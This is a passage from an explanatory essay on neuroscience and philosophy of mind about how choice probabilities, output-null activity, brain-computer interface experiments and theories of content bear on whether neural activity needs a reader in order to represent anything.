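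It is tempting to conclude that neurons with high choice probabilities contribute to the decision. Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, derived the mathematical relation that shows why this can be wrong. In the standard model, a decision neuron works like a linear classifier, with the weighted sum w·r of the sensory neurons' activity determining the choice. Let C be the matrix of noise covariances, whose entry Cᵢⱼ records how neurons i and j vary together when the stimulus stays the same. The correlation between neuron i and the weighted sum is then

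ρᵢ = (Cw)ᵢ / √(Cᵢᵢ wᵀCw).

If the noise is Gaussian and the animal makes each choice half the time, the choice probability is

CPᵢ = ½ + (2/π) arcsin(ρᵢ/√2),

or about ½ + 0.45ρᵢ when the correlation is weak. The weights appear only in the product Cw, so a neuron's choice probability depends on the weights of every neuron with which it shares noise.

If two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the decision depends only on the first, the readout weights are w = (1, 0). Multiplying by the covariance matrix C gives Cw = (1, 0.5), so the neurons' correlations with the decision variable are 1 and 0.5. The first neuron's choice probability is 1 and the second's is 0.73, although cutting the second neuron's connections would not change any decision.

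The opposite error is also possible. If the same two neurons have weights (1, −0.5), the decision neuron uses the second neuron to subtract some of the first one's noise. Cw is then (0.75, 0), so the second neuron has a choice probability of exactly 0.5 even though the decision depends on it.

A researcher who knows all the noise covariances can undo the mixing. In the first example, multiplying the correlations (1, 0.5) by the inverse of C gives back the weights (1, 0). Haefner and colleagues therefore argue that choice probabilities can reveal the readout when combined with other measurements. But the method needs the covariances among all the neurons that matter, and a sensory area has far more neurons than anyone can record. A researcher who had recorded only the second neuron could not discover that nothing reads it. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical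 areas* concludes that a choice probability reflects a neuron's connections to other neurons more than its part in perception.

*A note on choice and detect probabilities in the presence of choice bias* (Haefner, 2015) shows that choice probabilities move further from 0.5 when the animal favours one option. If it makes the same choice on 90% of trials, the distance from 0.5 grows by about 22%, even though the weights and the noise stay the same.

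Experimenters can sometimes test a simpler hypothesis, that the weights are the best ones for the task. Such weights compensate for the shared noise, so the covariances cancel out of the formula. According to *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, the correlation between a neuron and the animal's estimate should then equal the animal's threshold divided by the neuron's, where a threshold is the smallest difference that the animal, or an observer of the neuron's activity alone, can reliably detect. If a monkey's threshold is 1° and a neuron's is 4°, the correlation should be 0.25, which corresponds to a choice probability of 0.61. A clear departure from this pattern would count against an optimal readout.

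Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis, in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements in extrastriate visual cortex*, used unusual data to try to separate shared noise from readout. Neurons in area MSTd respond to the animal's direction of movement, using signals from vision and from the vestibular organs of the inner ear. Some, called "opposite" cells, prefer one direction by vision and roughly the reverse by the vestibular sense. When monkeys judged their direction by vision alone, these cells tended to have choice probabilities below 0.5, meaning that they fired more when the monkey chose the direction they did not prefer by vision.

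One possible explanation is that later neurons read every cell as evidence for its vestibular preference, even when the animal has only visual information. Another is that they ignore the opposite cells, which would then merely share noise with other cells that have the same vestibular preference. Gu and colleagues reproduced the pattern both ways in simulations with 1,000 neurons, but selective reading agreed better with the monkeys' performance and with the noise correlations measured in MSTd. This is a reasonable argument for selective reading, though it depends on how realistic the two simulated alternatives were.

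The standard model also assumes that signals travel only from the sensory neurons to the decision. *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* points out that the same basic association between activity and choice can arise if the influence runs the other way. When a monkey begins to favour "left", its brain might send signals back to the visual cortex that raise the activity of neurons preferring left. Their activity would then predict the choice because the choice had caused it.

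This problem seems to arise in practice in two areas of the parietal cortex, the ventral and lateral intraparietal areas (VIP and LIP). Neurons in both areas have large choice probabilities, but *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented by choice probabilities* cites evidence that inactivating VIP does not affect judgments of the direction of self-motion, and that inactivating LIP does not affect judgments of moving dots. Pohl and colleagues allow for such a case in their apple example, where activity spills over into an area that has no role in processing ripeness. They would call this activity sensitive to ripeness but not functional.

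Finding no effect of inactivation is not conclusive either, because the rest of the brain can adapt. The monkeys with partial MT lesions recovered completely within a week, although MT had clearly contributed to their judgments. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales* reports that inactivating LIP impairs decisions, but that the deficit fades within a session and across sessions, so an experiment that averaged over a long session could miss it.

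Combining the two methods is more informative. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex are represented in different local field potential bands* measured choice probabilities in the visual areas MT and V4 of four monkeys before and after silencing the local neurons. It used local field potentials, slow electrical signals that reflect the activity of many cells and partly survive the silencing. A decision-related signal that remains after the local neurons stop firing can't come from their spikes. The results suggest that signals in different frequency bands have different sources, so a single choice probability may mix several of them.

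### Activity that a reader ignores

Most of these experiments test whether a reader uses a particular neuron. For a population code, it is often more useful to test which patterns of activity across the neurons affect the reader.

Suppose a downstream neuron computes r₁ + r₂. Firing rates of 10 and 10 give it an input of 20, and so do rates of 15 and 5. Adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the activity vector leaves the sum untouched, while adding a multiple of (1, 1) changes it. The downstream neuron reads both cells but responds to only one of the two directions in which their joint activity can change. In general, if a reader computes several weighted sums at once, Wr, it ignores every change Δr for which

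WΔr = 0.

Changes in neural activity that leave the readout's output the same form its null space, and researchers call them output-null. The perpendicular directions, which do affect the output, are output-potent. If the readout takes three independent weighted sums of the activity of 100 neurons, 97 dimensions are output-null.

This offers an answer to the old puzzle of how the motor cortex can prepare a movement without causing it. When a monkey knows where it must reach but has to wait for a signal, many neurons in its motor cortex change their firing rates, yet its arm stays still. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed that the preparatory activity cancels out at the muscles. They fitted weighted sums of the neurons' activity to predict muscle activity during reaching, then applied the same weights to the waiting period. The preparatory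 activity fell mostly in the output-null dimensions. They found evidence of the same arrangement between the premotor cortex, where much of the preparation takes place, and the primary motor cortex.

A gate that blocked all signals to the muscles could also keep the arm still, but would not explain why preparatory activity avoids the output-potent dimensions. The main weakness of the evidence is that researchers estimated W by regression, so it is their own decoder, used in place of the spinal cord's actual readout.

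Activity is also output-null only for a particular reader. A neuron that computes r₁ − r₂ responds strongly to the change (1, −1) but not to (1, 1). To prepare a movement, activity that has no effect on the muscles must affect something else, and its most likely reader is the motor cortex itself. Recurrent connections there could turn an output-null pattern into an output-potent one when it is time to move.

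Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, applied the idea to two visual areas. They recorded from populations in V1 and V2 at the same time in anaesthetised monkeys that were shown moving stripes. They then subtracted the average response to each stimulus and used the remaining fluctuations in V1 to predict those in V2. An ordinary regression would allow each V2 neuron its own set of weights. They instead required the prediction to pass through a small number k of shared weighted sums,

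r_V2 ≈ U(Vr_V1),

where V reduces the V1 activity to k numbers and U turns these into predictions for V2. This has the same form as the factorised weights in Barak and Romani's account of the engineering framework, except that the matrices describe correlated fluctuations and not synapses.

A few dimensions of V1 activity predicted V2 activity about as well as the full regression did. Predicting the fluctuations of one group of V1 neurons from another group took more dimensions, so the small number needed for V2 doesn't seem to be just a result of V1 producing few patterns. The patterns that best predicted V2 were also not the largest fluctuations in V1. V2 therefore seems to follow only a limited selection of V1's activity, which the researchers called a communication subspace.

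Their method was observational, so it shares some of the limits of choice probability. V1 and V2 might fluctuate together because both receive signals from a third area, or because of the signals V2 sends back to V1. To confirm that V2 reads these dimensions, an experimenter would have to push V1's activity along them and find that V2 responds more than it does to equally strong pushes in other directions.

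### A decoder built by the experimenter

In a brain–computer interface, an algorithm converts recorded activity into the movement of a cursor or a robotic limb. The recorded neurons affect the cursor or limb only through this algorithm. The experimenter knows the algorithm's weights without having to infer them, and can change them to see how the brain responds.

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used this arrangement to have monkeys move a cursor through activity in their motor cortex. The researchers first found that ten dimensions captured most of the variation the neurons shared, and they called this space the intrinsic manifold. Their decoder converted the activity vector into ten numbers, which set the cursor's two-dimensional velocity. Once the monkeys could control the cursor well, the researchers switched to a new decoder.

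Some of the new decoders kept the ten dimensions but changed how each one moved the cursor. The monkeys could regain control by using their existing activity patterns for different movements, and they generally learned to do so within a day. Other decoders changed how individual neurons contributed to the ten dimensions, so good control required patterns outside the manifold. The monkeys made much less progress with these.

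For example, suppose the activities of two neurons, r₁ and r₂, normally rise and fall together, so their usual patterns are multiples of (1, 1). If a decoder moves the cursor to the right by r₁ + r₂, the monkey can easily learn to use it with the sign reversed, because it only has to produce low activity where it used to produce high activity. A decoder that computes r₁ − r₂ is much harder to learn, because the cursor moves only if the two activities differ. Both decoders are weighted sums, so a researcher could apply either to the recordings just as easily.

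This is a constraint on the neurons that produce the activity, while a communication subspace is supposed to be a constraint on what the receiving neurons use. The two can look alike in recordings. If r₁ and r₂ always change together, their natural activity can't show whether a downstream neuron reads r₁ + r₂, 2r₁ or 2r₂. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by stimulating only one of the two inputs.

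The experiment lasted only a day for each decoder, so it does not show that patterns outside the manifold are impossible. The neurons also kept their normal connections, and knowing the decoder for the cursor does not reveal what other parts of the brain read from them.

### The stimulus and the choice on the same trials

Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) combine several of these approaches in *Cracking the neural code for sensory perception by combining statistics, intervention, and behavior*. They argue that activity is a neural code for perception only if it carries information about the stimulus and the animal uses that same information to make its choice. They call this shared information intersection information.

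Measuring the two conditions separately is not enough. Suppose r₁ depends on the stimulus but does not affect the choice, while r₂ affects the choice but does not depend on the stimulus. A researcher could decode both the stimulus and the choice from the pair (r₁, r₂), even though the animal uses none of the pair's information about the stimulus.

Comparing individual trials helps to show whether an animal relies on the neural activity that a decoder reads. Suppose that over 100 trials the decoder identifies the stimulus correctly 80 times, and the animal also answers correctly 80 times. In one case, the animal is right on 76 of the 80 trials where the decoder is right and on only 4 of the 20 where the decoder is wrong. In another, the animal is right on 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20, or 80% in both groups. The overall scores are the same in both cases, but only in the first does the animal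 usually make a mistake when the decoder does, as we would expect if the animal relied on that activity.

The same pattern could arise if the animal relied on other neurons that shared noise with the recorded ones, as with the unread neuron described earlier, which had a choice probability of 0.73. Panzeri and colleagues therefore propose adding an intervention. Once experimenters have found which feature of the activity carries the information the animal appears to use, they would change that feature and check whether the animal's choices change as predicted.

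If the reader computes r₁ + r₂, adding activity in the pattern (1, 1) should change the choice, while adding it in the pattern (1, −1) should not. An ordinary electrode can't test this on neighbouring neurons because its current excites them together. Patterned light can come closer in animals whose neurons carry light-sensitive proteins, because it can excite chosen cells and, with a second protein, inhibit others. If both patterns changed the choice, r₁ + r₂ could not be all that the animal reads from these neurons, even if that sum had predicted its behaviour well.

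## Does a neural state need a reader in order to represent?

Suppose a surgeon cuts every fibre leaving a group of direction-tuned neurons in a monkey's area MT but leaves the incoming fibres intact. The neurons still fire when dots move across the monkey's visual field, and a researcher can still decode the dots' direction from their activity, but no other cell in the brain responds to them. Two scientists could agree on all of this but disagree about whether the neurons still represent the direction, because they have different ideas of what a representation is.

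### Information, usable information and used information

Baker and colleagues, who include philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, find three conceptions of representation in their fields. They don't rank the three, because each suits a different kind of research.

The most permissive conception treats representation as information, so an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence is not spurious. The cut neurons meet this standard, but so does a person's heart rate, which would represent excitement. This conception is useful for studying whether one layer of a network keeps everything relevant to a task and discards the rest, or for an early survey of what some neurons respond to.

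If a neural state represents whatever it carries information about, we can't single out one of several correlated things as what it represents. A V1 neuron that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a detail of some texture, so on this view it represents all three. The view also makes mistakes hard to describe. People wearing prism glasses that flip the image at first reach to the wrong side of an object, but their visual activity depends on the object's position as reliably as anyone else's. Nor does the view explain how brain activity can represent an imagined unicorn, since there is no unicorn for the activity to depend on.

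Other researchers treat representation as usable information. They require the information to be relevant to the system's goals, to be in a format that later stages could process, or both. A rat's brain might carry information about the texture of a maze's walls in a readable format, but the texture is irrelevant unless the rat could climb out. This conception lets a scientist explain how a system could perform a task. It also makes sense of imagination, since place-cell activity that traces a route the animal has never taken could help it plan. But the scientist has to assume what the task is and what kind of decoder the system has, and a state that meets these requirements may have no effect on anything.

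The strictest conception, representation as used information, requires the state to play a causal role in later processing or behaviour. Researchers who adopt it can explain how a system works and why it made a particular mistake. If a robot's hand closes on nothing, they look for the internal state that had the effect an object would normally have. But causes are hard to isolate in a brain, and finding one may not settle what it represents. Researchers have known for decades that neurons in the frog's optic tectum help trigger its snapping at prey, yet they still argue over whether the activity represents food or small moving objects.

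At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which conception of representation they had in mind in their own thinking and which they relied on in their publications. Some thought in terms of use but published on usability, or thought in terms of usability but published on information, and nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it fits the decoding literature, where researchers often believe that the brain uses what they have found before they can show that it does.

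### Four kinds of evidence

Pohl and colleagues take a different approach. They leave the definition of representation to philosophers and classify the evidence that neuroscientists offer when they claim that a response r represents a feature s. Three of their four dimensions have formulas:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)
specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)
invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s).

Here I is mutual information, n is another feature, and H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a variable is. The vertical bar means "given". Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about s that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that s accounts for. Invariance is high if n makes no further difference to the response once s is fixed.

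In the apple example, suppose that half the apples are ripe and a neuron has four equally common firing rates. The two higher rates occur only with ripe apples and the two lower ones only with unripe apples. Then H(s) is 1 bit, H(r) is 2 bits and I(s; r) is 1 bit. Sensitivity is 1, because the rate always reveals ripeness, but specificity is only 0.5. Invariance to colour is 0 if the apple's colour, which varies independently of ripeness, determines which rate of each pair occurs, and 1 if random noise determines it.

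None of these quantities refers to anything that happens after r, so cutting the neuron's output would not change them. Pohl and colleagues therefore add functionality. A response is functional if later processes that rely on information about s get it from r. They give no formula for this because "use implies causality", and neither correlations nor measures of information establish causes.

Observation can still provide some evidence that neural activity has a functional role. In one experiment, monkeys reported the tilt of a stimulus that sometimes contained no tilted pattern. The activity of single V1 neurons predicted the reported tilt better than chance even on those trials, which suggests that random fluctuations in V1 influenced the reports. This evidence has the same weaknesses as choice probability.

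Experiments on place cells are more convincing. When researchers stimulated cells for places that animals associated with a reward or the start of a task, the animals did what was appropriate there while they were somewhere else. Other researchers gave sleeping animals rewarding brain stimulation when place cells fired spontaneously. After waking, the animals headed for the corresponding places. In both cases the behaviour suited a particular place, which is much better evidence that the brain uses these cells as a guide to location than a general disturbance of behaviour would be.

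Neural activity can be functional without affecting behaviour. In monkeys, stimulating neurons in the frontal eye field increased the information that neurons in visual area V4 carried about a stimulus. This effect on V4 is evidence that the brain uses frontal eye field activity, even if the monkey's behaviour doesn't change.

But a response can be functional without representing exactly what researchers think it does. Inactivating number-sensitive neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys stopped the monkeys' behavioural responses to number, so the neurons mattered for those responses. Yet in one fMRI study of people, the preferred number in this part of the brain depended on the size of the items they saw. The activity might represent a mixture of number and size that is good enough for most tasks. To find out whether it represents number alone or a mixture, researchers have to vary size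 and number separately, which is a test of invariance. Pohl and colleagues therefore look for strong evidence in combinations of studies.

### The argument from explanation

The main argument for requiring a reader is short:

1. Scientists posit representations in order to explain behaviour.
2. Only states that affect later processing can explain behaviour.
3. Therefore, a state that nothing reads is not a representation.

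The claim about why scientists posit representations is true of much of cognitive neuroscience, but not of every field that uses the word. An engineer who reuses part of a trained network for a new task needs the right information in a convenient format, whether or not the original network used it. Baker and colleagues also point out that a representation is sometimes the thing to be explained. Saying that somebody can represent the meaning of "unicorn" describes an ability without explaining it. A defender can reasonably reply that the argument concerns only the representations that explain behaviour, but then its conclusion applies only to those representations, and the engineer can still call unread activity a representation.

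If explaining behaviour means identifying its causes, it is close to a truism that a neural state must affect behaviour to explain it. An unread state can appear in an explanation of a failure, as when a monkey can't judge motion because the activity that tracks the motion doesn't reach the rest of the brain. But in that case the missing connection explains the failure.

The more serious problem is that a state can have effects without having a reader. All neural activity uses oxygen and alters blood flow, but that does not make an artery a reader of visual motion. A stroke may change how a frog catches prey without representing anything. The premise has to be about effects that depend on the information the state carries, like those in the place-cell experiments. Showing only that damage to an area impairs a task does not meet this standard.

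Even with both premises repaired, the conclusion doesn't follow. Astronomers posited Neptune to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but Neptune would still exist if Uranus did not. The argument needs a further premise, that a representation, like a brake, is defined by the job it does. This is plausible, since nobody has found a physical feature that all representations share. But a brake in a box of spare parts is still a brake, even though it isn't slowing anything down. The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion, that a representation must belong to a kind of state that readers normally use, though that particular state may never have been read.

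### Does every reader need another reader?

The best-known objection to readers is that they lead to a regress. A person who intercepts a coded message can understand it only by knowing which signals stand for which things. If the brain's readers worked this way, the reader of the cricket's four neurons would need to represent the spikes, the wind and the relation between them. Those representations would need a reader of their own, and so on without end. Mirski and Bickhard, quoted in Romain Brette's *Neural coding*, call this "an infinite regress of interpretive homunculi". A homunculus is a little person in the head who looks at the brain's activity and understands it.

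The usual reply is that a reader can respond to a state without interpreting it, as a muscle does when it contracts in response to impulses. Baker and colleagues similarly define the user of a representation as the process or entity that the representation feeds into and that performs the task in question. The user may be a brain area that identifies faces or a whole mouse finding its way home. No further reader is needed, so the regress doesn't start.

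This reply makes readers very common. If a reader only has to respond, even the heater in the thermostat example is one. Baker and colleagues limit what counts as a reader by starting from a task, so whether a state has a reader depends partly on which tasks we attribute to the system. Appealing to a reader that understands nothing also doesn't explain where the meaning comes from. The imagined codebook reader supplied the meaning because it already understood both sides of the code. The reply therefore defeats the regress objection to requiring a reader, but it doesn't address Bickhard's complaint that calling activity a code doesn't explain its content.

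Another objection comes from scientific practice. Researchers described place cells in 1971, but the two experiments that used them to change behaviour date from 2015 and 2020. Researchers also knew by 1971 that MT neurons are tuned to direction, but the experiments that biased monkeys' judgments by stimulating MT came around 1990. If a representation needs a reader, it may seem that neuroscientists were not justified in speaking of representations before those experiments.

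This objection rests on a confusion between having a reader and being known to have one. If the rat's brain was using its place cells in 1971, those cells already had a reader. Researchers who called them representations were predicting that the brain used them, and later experiments supported that prediction. The history does show that researchers need a way to describe information whose use is still unknown, and the permissive conception provides one.

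### Whose code is it?

Brette agrees that codes need readers, but he concludes that the brain's representations are not codes. His paper *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) drew 27 commentaries, and he replied to them in *Neural coding*.

In a typical experiment, a researcher chooses a stimulus, records the spikes and finds that they depend on the stimulus. Because the researcher knows both the stimulus and the spikes, the spikes can serve as a sign that a particular stimulus was present. Brette argues that for the animal, the spikes are simply the activity of its brain. He accepts the correlation but objects to the claim that the brain decodes the spikes. A decoder converts a signal back into the terms of the original message, and the brain does not convert its activity back into wind directions or tilts. Pouget and colleagues made nearly the same observation in 2003, although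 they continued to speak of population codes.

Several commentators tried to define coding in a way that avoids the problem. Schultz and Gava called a neural code the set of rules that neurons obey, but they denied that heart cells encode running speed, even though these cells fire faster when an animal runs. Brette replied that their definition gives no reason to exclude the heart. Someone who thinks a code needs a reader can exclude it because the firing makes the heart contract, and nothing uses the firing as a measure of speed.

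De Wit and colleagues propose studying what the cortex, rather than the experimenter, can decode. Brette also objects to this proposal, on the grounds that only the experimenter literally decodes anything. This seems to be mostly a dispute about the word "decode". The proposal can be restated as asking which differences in activity affect downstream neurons. That is still a good question, and the experiments on MT and the superior colliculus partly answer it.

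Lehky and Sereno suggested that the code might be the relations between population responses, such as how similar the responses to two objects are. According to Brette, the responses have these relations, but only the observer notices them. Brette is right that similarity alone is not enough, but a downstream neuron that responded in much the same way to similar patterns would make the similarity matter to the animal without any observer.

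Two other exchanges are about whether the coding metaphor helps research. Garson argued that it allowed Edgar Adrian, in the early twentieth century, to ask how firing rates depend on the strength of a stimulus. Brette answers that scientists study how rain depends on atmospheric pressure without mentioning codes. Gallistel argued that an animal navigating by the sun has to subtract the sun's direction from its intended course, so its brain must encode both angles. Brette answers that this describes how a scientist would solve the problem and does not show how the animal solves it. The earlier example of eye position partly supports him, since neurons can produce the result of a subtraction without any cell performing it.

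Cao and Rathkopf offer a more limited defence, the most promising one, in *Modest and immodest neural codes* (2019). They argue that Brette's criticism applies to the codes that neuroscientists attribute to neurons, but not to "modest" codes that neurons themselves might learn. A neuron has no access to the wind, for example, but it might come to respond differently to different patterns of input because of what tends to follow them. Cao and Rathkopf warn that such codes would probably explain only a modest amount. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), Santoro, Hill and colleagues likewise find coding an insufficient guide to building an artificial system that learns to pursue goals in a changing environment. In Brette's summary of their commentary, an agent's actions affect what it encounters next, so there is no fixed set of stimuli to encode.

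Brette does allow the metaphor near the senses. The optic nerve is a bottleneck between the eye and the brain, so it is reasonable to ask how much information passes through it and how much noise is added. He also does not reject representation altogether. He thinks the arguments for it concern what people can do, and that a theory should explain it through processes with certain properties rather than stored messages.

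His criticism is strongest against researchers who find a correlation and assume that the brain uses it, the mistake that Ritchie and colleagues found in the decoder's dictum. It is weaker against researchers who have changed the activity and observed a suitable change in behaviour, because their results, even described without the word "code", show that something in the animal responds to the activity.

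### Have neuroscientists observed representations?

Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2018 that neuroscientists now routinely observe and manipulate neural representations in the laboratory, rather than merely positing them. On their account, these representations are therefore as real as neurons or spikes. If they are right, the argument from explanation is wrong to treat representations as posits that need justifying, since scientists can observe them.

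Marco Facchin has since denied that anyone has observed structural representations in the brain. These are inner maps or models that resemble what they represent. In his view, no report of neural activity, at any scale, describes one.

These claims conflict less than they seem, because they apply different standards for representation. In the MT experiments, researchers found that the neural activity carried information about direction and that changing the activity changed the monkeys' judgments accordingly. If that is enough for representation, they observed one. A structural representation also requires that the relations between inner states mirror relations in the world, and that the system use this resemblance. Making an animal act as if it were in a particular place doesn't show that its brain uses the relations between places. Researchers could test for this by altering the corresponding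 relations in the neural activity and checking whether the animal's route changes to match.

Baker and colleagues doubt that there is much left to ask about which states are really representations, given how many useful notions of representation there are. They think it is worth asking whether the brain has the structure that a particular theory attributes to it. Experiments are better suited to answering this question, but the answer won't satisfy someone who thinks only one notion captures how a state can be about something.

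### Four hard cases

The three conceptions give different answers when information and use come apart.

| Case | Representation as information | As usable information | As used information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with every outgoing fibre cut | Yes | Yes by format, no by access | No |
| An encrypted file | Usually | Only for a reader with the key | Only if something decrypts and uses it |
| A memory that nobody acts on | Yes | Yes | Depends on what counts as use |
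| Activity that only a machine decodes | Yes | Yes, for the machine | By the machine, but not by the brain |

Even researchers who think in terms of usability disagree about whether the cut neurons still represent anything. The neurons' activity has the same format as before, but some researchers also require that it be able to reach a process that could use it. On Pohl and colleagues' dimensions, the neurons can remain sensitive, specific and invariant but are no longer functional. Brette would presumably say that the activity now indicates a direction only to the observer.

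The comparison with brakes suggests the opposite. A brake is still a brake after someone cuts its cable, so the neurons with severed fibres might still represent direction because they belong to a kind that normally has readers. On this view, an identical group that grew without outgoing fibres and never had a reader would represent nothing, even though its activity and present connections would be the same. Anyone who accepts this has to hold that what a state represents can depend on its history.

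How much information the encrypted file carries about its message depends on the key. Suppose the message is a million random bits. If the key is equally long, random and used only once, each bit of the file can be the exclusive-or of a message bit and a key bit, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. The file alone then carries no information about the message, although the file and the key together determine it. If the method instead uses a 256-bit key, the file leaves at most 256 bits of uncertainty about the message, so statistically it carries almost all the information, but nobody without the key can feasibly extract it. Baker and colleagues say that such a file could represent its contents only for those who have the key and the means to decrypt it. A population code might likewise be readable by one brain area and useless to another.

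A memory that nobody acts on is the best case against requiring that a representation actually be used. Baker and colleagues describe a person who has memorised the sound of a foreign phrase without understanding it. The memory has little effect on how the person responds to speakers of the language, but after some lessons it may guide a reply. It would be odd to say that the phrase was not in memory until then, or that someone's memory of a fact represented nothing because they died before using it. Researchers can count storing a memory as a kind of use, but then the requirement is very easy to meet. It seems better to require a reader that would respond in the right circumstances. A memory meets this condition even if those circumstances never arise, but the neurons with cut fibres don't.

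If only a machine decodes the activity, the reader is outside the brain. This is also the case in which "decoding" is literally correct by Brette's standard, because the machine converts activity into an estimate of an intended movement or another external quantity. If the estimate moves a cursor for a paralysed person, it is natural to count the machine as part of the system that performs the task. But if a researcher computes the estimate a year later for a journal article, the activity has done nothing for the person, and it is harder to see why it should represent anything for them.

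The machine may also use the activity for something unrelated to its role in the brain. Baker and colleagues give the example of a security system that recognises people by their electroencephalogram, a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. The pattern may occur because the person is thinking about a word, and it might represent that word for the brain. But the system uses the pattern only to identify the person, so for the system it represents who the person is.

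## What fixes the content when the input and the reader disagree?

When someone wears prism glasses that swap left and right, an apple 10° to the left produces the visual activity that apples 10° to the right used to produce, and the person reaches to the right. While the glasses stay on, apples on the left cause this activity, but the neurons that guide the arm respond as if the apple were on the right. People who agree that the activity represents the apple's position can still disagree about which position it represents. It might correctly represent the apple as being on the left but lead to a bad reach, or it might falsely represent the apple as being on the right.

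The dispute over what activity in a frog's retina represents raises a similar question. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described retinal cells that respond to small, dark, fly-sized spots. In a pond such a spot is usually an insect, and the frog snaps at it. If an experimenter flicks a pellet past, the frog snaps at that too. The cells respond to small, dark, moving objects whether or not they are food, but snapping is useful only when they are.

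A reader can be mismatched to a code without making mistakes. Eyherabide (2016) found in *Neural Stochastic Codes, Encoding and Decoding* that a decoder built from degraded responses can work optimally on better ones. Theories of content differ most when the mismatch does cause mistakes.

### Content from the input

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it. This has some appeal, since activity that never depended on flies could hardly be about flies, and a tuning curve measures the dependence directly. But like the view of representation as information, the theory has trouble explaining mistakes. The frog's cells would represent "fly or pellet", so snapping at a pellet would not be a mistake. In *Neurocomputational models*, Eliasmith criticises neuroscientists for often relying on a theory of this kind. A cell that fires when a monkey sees a face might also respond to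 untested objects, or the monkey's brain might be unable to use the cell to detect faces.

To allow for error, Fred Dretske proposed in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that a state acquires its content during a learning period, after which other causes can produce it by mistake. But a pellet would have triggered the frog's cells during the learning period too, and it seems arbitrary to leave pellets out of the content just because none happened to appear. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed instead that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It gets that function when learning connects it to a movement because of what it indicates. This account allows for error, but it also makes content depend partly on the reader. The account still doesn't separate flies from small dark things if the two always went together while the animal was learning.

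Marius Usher offered a statistical solution in 2001. On his account, a state represents the kind of object most likely to cause it, which may differ from the object that did cause it. Suppose a state occurs in 80% of an animal's encounters with cows and 10% of its encounters with horses, and that horses are ten times as common. In 110 encounters, cows produce the state 8 times and horses 10 times. Most occurrences therefore come from horses, but Usher's measure compares the probability of the state given each animal with its overall probability:

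cow: log₂(0.80 / 0.164) = 2.3 bits
horse: log₂(0.10 / 0.164) = −0.7 bits.

The state represents cows, and the ten occurrences caused by horses are errors. This works well for errors due to noise or poor viewing conditions. It works badly for the frog, because an experimenter could design a black dot that triggers the cells more reliably than any fly. The cells would then represent such dots, and every response to a fly would be an error.

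Baker and colleagues describe two other ways to allow for error, using the example of an electrical socket that looks like a face. In the first case, the socket produces the same activity in the fusiform face area as a real face. Judged by information alone, the activity represents "face or face-like object". If researchers assume that the area's task is to identify people, the response to the socket counts as an error. In the second case, faces and sockets produce slightly different activity, but no linear decoder can separate them perfectly. If the brain reads the activity linearly, items on the wrong side of the best boundary count as misrepresented. Both solutions depend on an assumption about how the brain uses the activity, so the input does not fix the content by itself.

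### Content from the reader

In Ruth Millikan's theory, the content of the frog's activity, like that of the monkeys' alarm calls, depends on the reader's response. The activity represents the condition that made past responses succeed and so explains why frogs kept snapping. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors because it brought them food, so the cells' activity represents food. A pellet is not food, so the activity it causes is false, although the retina is working normally.

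This theory can also explain signals that are usually wrong. Baker and colleagues point out that fleeing from a harmless animal does much less harm than failing to flee from a predator, so frequent false alarms may be useful. If only one rustle in ten comes from a fox, a rabbit's alarm state is a poor indicator of foxes. It can still represent a fox, because the occasional escape from a real fox explains why rabbits run.

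It is harder to say which of the reader's effects fixes the content. Snapping puts something in the frog's mouth, swallowing puts it in the stomach, digestion provides nutrients, and nutrients help the frog survive and reproduce. For all this to succeed, the object must be catchable, edible and free of dangerous parasites. The activity might represent any of these conditions or all of them together. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to theories based on biological function is that they can't assign determinate functions, and so can't assign determinate contents.

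Karen Neander avoids much of this indeterminacy by limiting the content to what the animal can detect. A frog can't detect nutrients at a distance, so on her theory its cells represent something small, dark and moving. In experiments, frogs respond to cardboard shapes as they do to worms, which fits this view because the shapes share only a worm's general outline and movement. But the experiments don't refute Millikan, who would expect the same response and call it a mistake. Neander's theory has the opposite problem. The pellet is small, dark and moving, so the cells represent it correctly, and the only errors left are ones such as a damaged cell firing when nothing is there.

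The cells could have both contents. The frog finds food because they respond to small dark moving things, and the response is useful because these things are usually food. When a pellet goes past, the activity correctly represents it as small, dark and moving but wrongly represents it as food. This description is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the hope that each state has exactly one content.

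Rosa Cao, in *A Teleosemantic Approach to Information in the Brain* (2012), asked whether single neurons are readers in Millikan's sense. She argued that a reader must be able to gain something from its environment by responding to the signal, and must have some flexibility in its response. A neuron receives chemical signals from other cells and has little access to anything beyond them. Cao concluded that communication between single neurons is at best weakly meaningful, and that representing the outside world requires a reader at the level of the whole organism. On this view, the frog's neural activity can represent things in the pond, but it is difficult to say what one brain area represents for the next.

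### Theories that combine the two

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) sets two conditions for representation, which Burnston explains in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*. An internal state must stand in an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation or a correspondence of structure, and the system must have a task function, a beneficial outcome that it produces reliably because of evolution, learning or design. The state represents the feature whose relation to it the system exploits in performing the task. Shea doesn't require a separate reader that defines what each state means.

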